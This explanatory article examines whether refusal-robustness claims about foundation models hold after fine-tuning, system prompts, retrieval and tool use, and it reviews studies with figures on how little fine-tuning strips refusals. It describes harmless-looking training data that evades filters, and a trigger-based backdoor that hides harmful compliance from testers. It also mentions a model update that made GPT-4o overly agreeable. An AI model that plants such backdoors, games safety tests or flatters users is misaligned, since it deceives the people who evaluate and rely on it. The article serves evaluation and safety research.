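# Whether robustness claims about a foundation model survive fine-tuning and integration

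## What a robustness claim covers and what changes before a model is used

A foundation model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and other chat assistants, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. Before releasing one, the developer normally tests how well it resists misuse and publishes the results, often in a document called a system card. Such a result is a robustness claim, meaning a statement that a named model, in a named configuration, keeps its failure rate below a stated level on stated inputs. Tests for misuse usually measure refusal robustness, which is how reliably the model declines harmful requests, including requests worded to get past its training.

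People often end up using a different system from the one that was tested. Suppose that a company releases a chat model and reports that the model gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of harmful test requests. A software firm then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of several thousand ordinary questions and answers about outpatient care. Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose on data with no harmful content is called benign fine-tuning. A clinic buys the fine-tuned model, writes its own standing instructions for it, connects it to the clinic's leaflets and treatment protocols, and lets it book appointments and file requests for repeat prescriptions. When a patient asks this system how many of her tablets she can safely take, it is unclear which of the original test results still apply.

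Strictly, none of the company's test results apply to the system in use, because the company tested different weights, under different instructions, without the leaflets or the booking system. The results may still be a decent guide, but that depends on how much each change affects the failure rate, which only further evidence can show.

The company that releases the model is the provider, the firm that changes it is the modifier, and the clinic that uses it is the deployer. One company can fill all three roles, and EU law defines them in its own way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised the clinic's problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a law firm's client alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled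 Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model inside it. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open which functions count as devices, so it might not cover the clinic's assistant. The modifier faces a difficulty in either case. According to the summary in Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a third-party model may shape a device's refusal behaviour while the device maker has limited access to information about that model.

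### The claim in symbols

The provider's claim fits on one line:

**F(w, c) ≤ e on D**

The letter w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into a reply. The letter c stands for the configuration, which is everything that surrounds the weights in use: instructions, retrieved documents, tools, filters and sampling settings. D is the set of test inputs and e is the threshold, 0.01 in the example. F is the failure rate, and writing it out brings two more parts into view:

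**F(w, c) = average, over requests x in D, of J(x, R(w, c, a(x)))**

For each harmful request x, an assumed attacker submits a version a(x), which may be x unchanged. The model with weights w in configuration c returns a reply R. The judge J compares R with the original request and gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This simplifies the notation that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to work out when two failure rates are comparable.

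In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that the observed rate F depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling, as well as the model. A tester can therefore change F without changing the model, by altering any of the other four. For example, if the attacker gets ten attempts at each request instead of one, and a single success counts, the rate can only stay the same or rise.

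Even with every part fixed, a test only estimates the failure rate over all the requests that D stands for, and the simplest limit on that estimate is sample size. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent requests would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299, the figure Kaur gives. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same threshold takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. Kaur adds two conditions that more requests alone do not meet. The test inputs must resemble those of deployment, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model rather than success on the particular test items. A patient's question about her own tablets probably resembles few entries on a list of harmful test requests.

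What the clinic would like to rely on is a much stronger statement:

**F(w′, c′) ≤ e for every w′ in W and every c′ in C**

Here W is a class of weight changes and C a class of configurations. The provider tested one pair, (w, c). A single bad pair refutes the stronger claim, and no list of good pairs proves it unless someone can also argue that the failure rate barely moves between the pairs tested and the rest. (Formal robustness certificates supply such an argument by proof, for narrow and exactly defined changes.)

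The scope of the claim therefore depends heavily on how W and C are defined. If W includes every possible weight change, the claim cannot realistically hold for a capable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss* model card that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models to bypass their refusals. If W contains only the original w, the claim becomes closer to the provider's. The useful classes lie in between, for example "fine-tuning on data that passes a stated filter" or "any instructions that the usage policy allows".

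A provider can also leave a margin between the failure rate it measures and the limit it claims. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on models that recognise when someone is testing them, distinguishes the rate of misbehaviour in testing from the rate in deployment. In one example in the paper, a model misbehaves in 5% of test cases, and the claim is that the deployment rate stays at or below 10%. The claim therefore holds as long as the rate rises by no more than five percentage points. The same approach works for fine-tuning, provided that somebody has measured how large a rise to expect.

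Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any such claim into two assertions. The first is that someone evaluated a particular configuration, including its weights, and found the property. The second is that the system now in use is that configuration. The second can be false while the first is true. In the clinic's case, nobody lied and the test may have been excellent, but it was done on a different configuration. The tested model can also be the more specialised one. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, objects to published claims that describe a privately specialised version, because outside developers ship the general base model and cannot examine the specialised one.

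### Where refusals come from

A developer first pre-trains a chat model to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus. At that stage, the model will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. It learns to refuse such requests in post-training, the later phase in which the developer shapes it into an assistant.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow safety policies. In the supervised stage, OpenAI attaches the relevant safety policy to a request, has a model reason through the policy and reply, and discards the replies that a judge model finds unsafe. It then removes the policy text and trains the model to imitate the remaining replies, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the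 model writes its own replies, and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely. In the older version of the method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Yuan and colleagues think a boundary between complying and refusing is brittle because it depends on the intent a request reveals. A model can answer a neutral request for information but refuse a request for the same information when it includes an open threat. Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the reply instead. The reward is r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1 and s runs from 0 (a severe violation of policy) to 1 (no violation). A reply with s = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, so training favours partial, general answers where the policy allows them.

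Whichever reward the developer uses, the learned refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and pharmacology. The model has no separate refusal component that someone modifying it later could leave unchanged.

### Why a refusal rate is an imperfect measure

To measure refusal robustness, a tester needs a list of harmful requests, a judge and a rule for counting. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another model, called a safety judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses two safety judges. One, trained on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of request and reply, classifies each reply as complying or refusing. The other, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labels each reply as harmful or not. Their labels give the refusal rate and the harmful-response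 rate (the share of harmful test requests that receive a response judged harmful).

A model's refusal rate and its rate of harmful answers do not add up to 100%, as *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) notes of its own measurements. Of a hundred harmful requests, a model might refuse 60 and answer 5 harmfully. The other 35 replies could be harmless general information, but a reply can also be labelled "non-harmful" for less reassuring reasons. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) lists misunderstanding, declining because of the language of a retrieved page or of the answer, and unusable text. This matters especially for modified models, since a model damaged by fine-tuning can look safe only because it no longer answers properly.

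A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score but is useless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore pairs its rate of harmful compliance with an over-refusal rate, the probability that a model turns down a harmless request. Over-refusal is also a hazard for the clinic, since the patient with the tablets may need an answer, or at least the number of a poisons line.

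A robustness claim also depends on what the judge counts as a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to record no refusal whenever a reply contains any substantive answer, even after a warning, or is garbled and does not clearly decline. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports dropping an existing judge's instructions because they counted partial refusals as refusals. Judges also disagree about harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) prints a reply that faithfully translates a sentence praising smoking and dismissing its dangers; one safety judge labels the reply safe and another labels it unsafe.

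Testers usually check an automatic judge by having people label a sample of replies. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had two annotators label replies without seeing the model's name, the configuration or the automatic labels. It then compared their verdicts with the judges' using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The check holds only for the kind of reply in the sample, so if fine-tuning makes a model's replies look different, the tester has to check the judge again.

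### Changes to the weights, the input and the model's reach

Fine-tuning is the main way to change a model's weights, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as routine for ordinary users. Much of it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. If a layer's weights form a d × k matrix W₀, LoRA replaces it with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. People also merge released models or compress them by storing the weights at lower precision. Any model made by changing a released model's weights is a derivative.

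Changes to the input do not alter the model's weights. The clinic's standing instructions form a system prompt, which is text that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages. Its leaflets enter through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Both add text to the input, and a test run without that text did not cover its effect.

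Changes to the model's reach affect what can happen as a result of a reply. An agent scaffold is software that lets a model act over many steps and call tools, such as the clinic's booking and prescription functions. Filters also affect reach, because they screen requests or replies and block some of them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the usual arrangement, in which further layers of protection surround a model trained to respond safely. Tools change what counts as a failure. A model with a prescription function can wrongly file a request, and a judge that reads only the text of replies may miss it. Sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words, do not fit neatly into any of these groups, but a test still has to fix them.

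Who can make which change depends on how the provider offers the model:

| Form of access | Weights | Input | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone with a copy, by any method | Anyone who runs it | Anyone who runs it, including the choice to run no filters |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The customer supplies data; the provider runs the training and can screen the data | The customer, and users through their messages | The customer adds tools; the provider can keep its own filters in place |
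| Plain interface | The provider only | The customer, and users through their messages | The customer adds tools; the provider can keep its own filters in place |

Sources disagree about how much the difference between the top two rows matters. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, argue that a hosted service brings a closed model's risks close to those of an open one, because customers can alter the model's behaviour without holding its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) replies in effect that a provider can detect misuse of a hosted service and revoke access, but can do neither once the weights are public. They can both be right, since the first argument concerns what customers can do to the model and the second concerns how the provider can respond. But detection and revocation do little to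 help people who modify a model honestly, because they are not misusing it. Henderson and colleagues imagine a school app developer who fine-tunes a model without realising that changing the weights has removed its safety measures.

Even in the bottom row, where a claim seems most likely to survive, the provider can change the weights without changing the model's name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name stayed the same throughout, so people who had evaluated the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. A clinic using GPT-4o through the plain interface could have been running a different model without having changed anything itself. The FDA is now asking for comment on how device makers should detect such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's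 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

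## How little fine-tuning removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 in 2023

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its main chat models at the time. Meta had already released the weights of its Llama 2 models, with a guide that suggested fine-tuning them for particular products. Both companies had worked hard to train these models to refuse harmful requests. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that customers could undo much of that work with very little further training, and that some would do so by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) presented the final version, which has the same main results, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Much of the later research builds on this paper.

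The researchers tried three kinds of training data: openly harmful examples, examples that look harmless but are designed to weaken refusals, and ordinary datasets that a customer might use in good faith.

### The models, the test and the judge

The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion weights. The researchers had Llama 2's weights and controlled the whole fine-tuning process, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo they could only upload data and choose the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The two models therefore cover both forms of access that let a customer change a model's weights.

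The test set had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. Qi and colleagues left out some prohibited uses, including diagnosis and treatment advice, because the unmodified OpenAI models already complied with most of those requests. The clinic patient's question about her tablets is close to that omitted category.

GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request), based on the usage policy, the request and a set of scoring rules. The study's harmful-response rate is the share of replies that scored 5. This standard is strict because a reply with prohibited content that did not directly fulfil the request scored 4 and did not count towards the rate.

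For each dataset, the researchers used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so a change in the rate comes from the weights. In the notation of the previous section, they compared F(w, c) with F(w′, c). The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ between datasets mainly because each dataset had its own system prompt.

| Training data | Model | Examples | Epochs | Harmful-response rate before | After |
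|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 5 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Openly harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 5 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Openly harmful | Llama 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | Llama 2 | 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmless-looking, intended to weaken refusals | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 10 | 0% | 87.3% |
| Harmless-looking, intended to weaken refusals | Llama 2 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 72.1% |
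| Alpaca (ordinary) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 50,000 | 1 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | Llama 2 | about 50,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14,624 | 1 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | Llama 2 | 14,624 | 1 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (ordinary, with images) | Llama 2 | about 80,000 | 1 | 0% | 18.8% |

### Fine-tuning to remove refusals

Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from almost always refusing harmful requests to almost always complying, and cost less than $0.20. Ninety more examples raised its compliance rate by only three percentage points. Llama 2 needed a little more data. Its compliance rate reached 80% with fifty examples and stayed there with a hundred. Its ten-example run updated the weights only five times. The test used hundreds of harmful requests that were not among the training examples, so the models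 had not simply memorised the answers.

OpenAI's screening of customer uploads stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter filter could have caught them, since the GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the worst score. The ten harmless-looking examples contained nothing toxic and passed every filter the researchers tried, including the GPT-4 judge. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

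This result shows that fine-tuning on data that passed the filters available in 2023 could remove refusals from both models. It undermines one of the narrower claims a provider might make, that refusals survive any fine-tuning on data that passes a stated filter.

Testing the finished model works better than screening the data, but a malicious modifier can get around that too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 examples to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a hidden trigger. The model responded harmfully to 4.2% of the test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A clinic that bought this model and ran the same 330 requests without the trigger would have seen a rate not far above the original 1.8% and had little reason to worry.

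### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Most customers don't want to weaken a model's refusals. The software firm in the earlier example only wanted better answers about outpatient care, so the results for ordinary data matter most to it. To test ordinary data, Qi and colleagues used three public datasets. Alpaca contains instructions and replies that an older OpenAI model generated. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the examples in Dolly. LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images, and developers use it to train text models to accept images as well.

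The rate of harmful responses rose in all five combinations of model and dataset. After one epoch on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded harmfully to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18, and Llama 2 to 53, up from one. These effects are much smaller than those of the hostile data, and most requests still did not get a fully harmful reply. But a claim that Llama 2's failure rate was below 1% would have been true before fine-tuning and false afterward, when the rate was about 16%. That increase took one epoch on a popular dataset, with the training settings that Meta's guidelines recommended.

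Before training, the researchers removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to simulate a customer who takes no deliberate safety precautions. A customer who downloaded either dataset unaltered would have kept those examples, which might have limited the loss of refusals. When the researchers mixed between 250 and 1,000 separate safety examples into the stripped Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was around 20–22% instead of 31.8%, still about four times the starting rate.

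The size of the effect also depends on the test. A second test used a public list of 520 harmful requests and a program that judged responses by searching for refusal phrases. On this test, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0.8% to 20.2%, but Llama 2's from 0% to only 5.2%. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate to 95.6%. The finding that hostile data removes most refusals therefore holds up well when the test changes. Ordinary data does damage on both tests, but for Llama 2 the damage is a third as large on this one as on the other.

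The choice of automatic check changes the measured failure rate even more. Qi and colleagues applied several checks to the replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to the 330 requests after training on Alpaca. The failure rate was 44.6% by phrase search and 31.8% by GPT-4's ratings. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.8% of the replies, and two other toxicity detectors flagged less than 1% each. These three tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, so they miss a politely written plan for a fraud. A customer who relied on one of them would have concluded that fine-tuning had done almost no harm.

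The damage also varied across the 11 categories. For both models and all the ordinary datasets, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for most other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the companies' safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, though they allow that the pre-training data could be responsible. An average over all 11 categories hides these differences, so a customer whose product deals with money would want the separate figures.

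### How the training settings changed the result

Two customers who fine-tune the same model on the same data can produce models with quite different refusal rates. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca for one epoch with different learning rates and batch sizes. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples in each update, so a smaller batch means more updates per epoch. With 50,000 examples, a batch size of 128 gives about 390 updates and a batch size of 16 gives about 3,100.

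| Batch size | Harmful-response rate at the recommended learning rate | At 2.5 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (recommended) | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harmful-response rate at every batch size. Smaller batches generally made things worse, although the difference between 128 and 64 at the recommended learning rate was a single request. The researchers think that large, unstable updates push the model further from its safety training. From the gentlest settings to the harshest, the rate nearly tripled with no change to the data. Anyone making a claim about what happens after benign fine-tuning therefore has to name the training settings as well as the dataset.

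GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful replies when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca for longer. GPT-4 judged 31.8% of its replies fully harmful after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that this decline came from overfitting rather than a recovery of refusals, meaning that the model had fitted the training examples so closely that it became worse at answering other requests, including harmful ones. The search for refusal phrases offers some support. Between three and five epochs, the share of replies without a refusal phrase hardly changed (from 37.9% to 37.3%), while the share judged fully harmful fell by four points.

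Fine-tuning methods that use less compute gave no protection. After one epoch on Alpaca, Llama 2's harmfulness rate was 25.2% with LoRA, compared with 16.1% when the researchers trained all the weights. But the LoRA run used the recommended batch size of 16, and training all the weights with that batch size gave 23.6%, so the results don't show that LoRA is worse.

### Parallel studies and OpenAI's response

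Two other groups removed refusals from larger models in the same period. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on 340 examples raised GPT-4's rate of harmful responses from 6.8% to 94.9% on 59 test requests, at an estimated cost of under $245. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that fine-tuning for less than $200 cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model from 95% to 0.6% on 783 questions.

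Those costs include preparing the training data, while Qi and colleagues' much lower figure of $0.20 covers only the training. Training costs for open-weight models also fell quickly. In *Badllama 3* (2024), renting the hardware cost under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version, and a free cloud service was enough for the smaller one. The amount of data needed shrank as well. Microsoft (2026) reported on its security blog in February that training with a single prompt made all 15 language models it tested much more willing to answer harmful requests.

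Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them and expected that the company might add protections, but they did not name any. Zhan and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI on their tests, report that OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs out of fine-tuning data after they disclosed their findings. This made the attack harder, but their own training examples still got through. A later paper, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), found the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning more effective, since it blocked the harmful datasets the researchers submitted.

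In the same tests, the filter let benign datasets through, as would be expected, and training on them raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Qi and colleagues found a much smaller rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca, from 1.29 to 2.47, although the models, datasets and test requests were not all the same.

### Limits of the study

Both models are more than three years old, and OpenAI and Meta have long since replaced them, so nobody should read the percentages as estimates for a current model. Anyone with a copy of the Llama 2 weights can still repeat that half of the study. Repeating the GPT-3.5 Turbo half depends on what OpenAI offers and how it screens data, and Qi and colleagues warned at the time that new protections might prevent others from reproducing it.

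The test used direct requests, each in a single message, with no attempt to persuade the model. This makes the original models look safer than they were. Lermen and colleagues found that unmodified Llama 2 chat models refused only 35–55% of harmful requests when a simple trick was used in the wording. Against an attacker who knew the trick, fine-tuning would have removed much less protection than the fall from near-perfect refusal suggests. The direct test is a better match for the honest customer, whose users mostly ask plainly for what they want.

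The headline figures also rely on a single judge, GPT-4. Qi and colleagues checked its scores against their own on 400 replies. Agreement was moderate on the five-point scale (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54) and good when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful (0.79). But all 400 replies came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 judged Llama 2. The two-category comparison also used a score of 3 as the threshold for harmful, while the published rates count only scores of 5.

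For a business customer, the study's most serious gap is that it did not measure whether fine-tuning on ordinary data made the models better at a task. Qi and colleagues did measure general ability, on a benchmark scored from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning, 7.46 after training on 100 openly harmful examples and 6.68 after training on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset that the researchers describe as a stand-in for a customer's own data. They found the larger drop with Alpaca unsurprising because OpenAI had already trained the model on better material. But a real customer would probably have discarded the Alpaca model. A firm that fine-tunes for a narrow purpose usually compares several versions and keeps the one that does its job best, and these experiments cannot show how many refusals that version would have lost.

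## Why small weight updates weaken refusals

The 2023 experiments showed that a few weight updates could remove most of a model's refusals, but did not explain why. Researchers have since proposed several explanations. The differences between them matter for robustness claims because, if only some kinds of fine-tuning weaken refusals, a provider could make a claim that covers the rest.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

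A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the model's choice of the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. Qi also led the 2023 study.

In their tests, the Llama 2 chat model opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also made the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, start its replies with a short refusal. Its harmful-response rate on the 330 requests from the 2023 study fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. The base model has presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help.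 Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model to open with a refusal, without changing how it writes the rest of a reply.

To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the safety-trained model with the base model token by token. They took a harmful request x and a complete harmful answer y, and at each position k they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

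**D(k) = sum, over all possible next tokens v, of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))**

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives v as the next token, after x and the first k − 1 tokens of y, and q(v) is the base model's probability. The divergence is zero when the two models predict the same thing and grows as their predictions differ. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, it was much larger at the first few positions than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. When the first five tokens of its reply came from a harmful answer, Llama 2 chat's harmful-response rate was 42.1%, and with forty it was 57.0%.

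Qi, Panda and colleagues think this pattern comes from how developers train models. People who write example replies do not write ones that start helping with a crime and refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful text to penalise later in the reply. Other training methods can have more effect on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard one, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.

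### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies, and that the probability of refusal is 0.99. The log-odds of refusal are then ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. Log-odds are a natural unit because the model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities only at the end.

| Fall in the log-odds | Log-odds afterwards | Probability of complying |
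|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 4.6 | 0 | 50% |

The first fall of 3 in the log-odds adds 16 percentage points, and a further fall of 1.6 adds another 33. A steady decline in the log-odds therefore looks slow at first and then much faster when measured in percentage points.

Testers also may not be able to tell from a high refusal rate how close a model is to that collapse. For example, if two models refuse with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, a test with 330 requests would probably find no failures in either. But if the same fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of both by 4.6, the first will comply about 9% of the time and the second about 1%. In real models, the log-odds differ from one request to the next and the decision can take several tokens, but testers face the same difficulty.

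### How fine-tuning moves the first tokens

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the training answers more probable, and the training signal is strongest at tokens to which the model gave a low probability. A safety-trained model gives the start of a harmful answer a very low probability, but predicts the rest fairly well once given that start. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on 100 harmful examples, the training signal was therefore much stronger at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. Its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

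Their explanation for benign fine-tuning is less direct. A chat model usually opens ordinary replies with a friendly formula, while the answers in a dataset for summarising or writing database queries start straight away. Training has to remove the formula, which changes the first tokens a lot, and the researchers suggest that these changes also disrupt refusals. The timing fits this explanation, since Llama 2's rate when fine-tuned on a summarisation dataset reached 22.1% after ten updates and was still only 25.5% after more than 600.

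The researchers present this part as a hypothesis, and their results give some reason for caution. Gemma had the same shallow pattern and opened 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests with the same three words, yet training on the summarisation data raised its rate of harmful replies only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama 2's, but training on harmful examples with that setting still raised harmful replies to 81.6%.

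Qi, Panda and colleagues also got mixed results when they protected the first tokens. They penalised large changes to the first five tokens and made the first ten updates gentler. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2's attack success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, while the gentler start alone made no difference (89.4%). This is good evidence that the first tokens matter when the data is harmful. With the summarisation data, the gentler start alone kept the rate at 3.8%, while the penalty alone left it at 23.1%, so the size of the early updates seems to have mattered more there than which tokens they affected. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper (2025), they state that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

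### Whether safety depends on a few directions in the weights

Other explanations start from the weights instead of the tokens. One can picture a model as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and fine-tuning as a path through that space. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made a model's safety collapse. Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in the space.

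If so, it is odd that benign fine-tuning does any damage. A random step in a space of n dimensions has about d/n of its squared length in any d chosen directions. With 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, for example, that share is one part in 7 million, so training on arithmetic should barely move the weights in those directions.

Springer and colleagues answer that the path of fine-tuning is curved. It may start out at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training objective bends it towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance:

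**damage ≥ constant × λ × γ² × t⁴**

In this formula, λ is how sharply safety falls off in the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the new task bends the path towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by sixteen. The account predicts that fine-tuning does little damage at first and a great deal later, so a check after the first few updates would be falsely reassuring. But the result applies only to early training, and the proof assumes that the original model was already optimal on safety, which no real model is. "Damage" here means a fall in the probability of the desired replies, which is not the same as the harmful-response rate.

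Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, they identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. Harmful updates lay in these directions to the same extent as updates from training on maths problems, which suggests the directions are not specific to safety. When the researchers kept only the part of the maths update in these directions, the model got better at maths than it did with an equally large part in random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful, so small steps in these directions have large effects whatever the training is for.

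They then trained on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, and removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting weight update. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability, which fell faster than when they removed random directions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive directions by how much a small step changes the model's safe replies, while Ponkshe and colleagues define them by how far training moved the weights, so the directions may differ. Safety could also depend heavily on a few directions that useful abilities depend on too. The practical disagreement is about the robustness claim that refusals survive any fine-tuning that stays out of the safety directions. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that a customer who accepted that restriction would often get a less useful model.

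### Whether the model still recognises harmful requests

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that stops refusing after benign fine-tuning still recognises harmful requests but answers them anyway. On this account, safety training builds a route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and benign fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, which brought its harmful-response rate to 0%. Fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. To see what had changed, they compared the model's score for the most likely refusal token with its score for the most likely compliance token. The difference between the two is, in effect, the log-odds from the toy example. They estimated this difference at every layer the model uses to process text. After fine-tuning, the refusal score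 still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

They also copied internal states from the safe version of the model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. That result was almost inevitable, because almost no computation follows the final layer and replacing its output nearly amounts to replacing the answer. Copying states from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the damage was in the later layers, since they failed to turn the safe model's intermediate state into a refusal.

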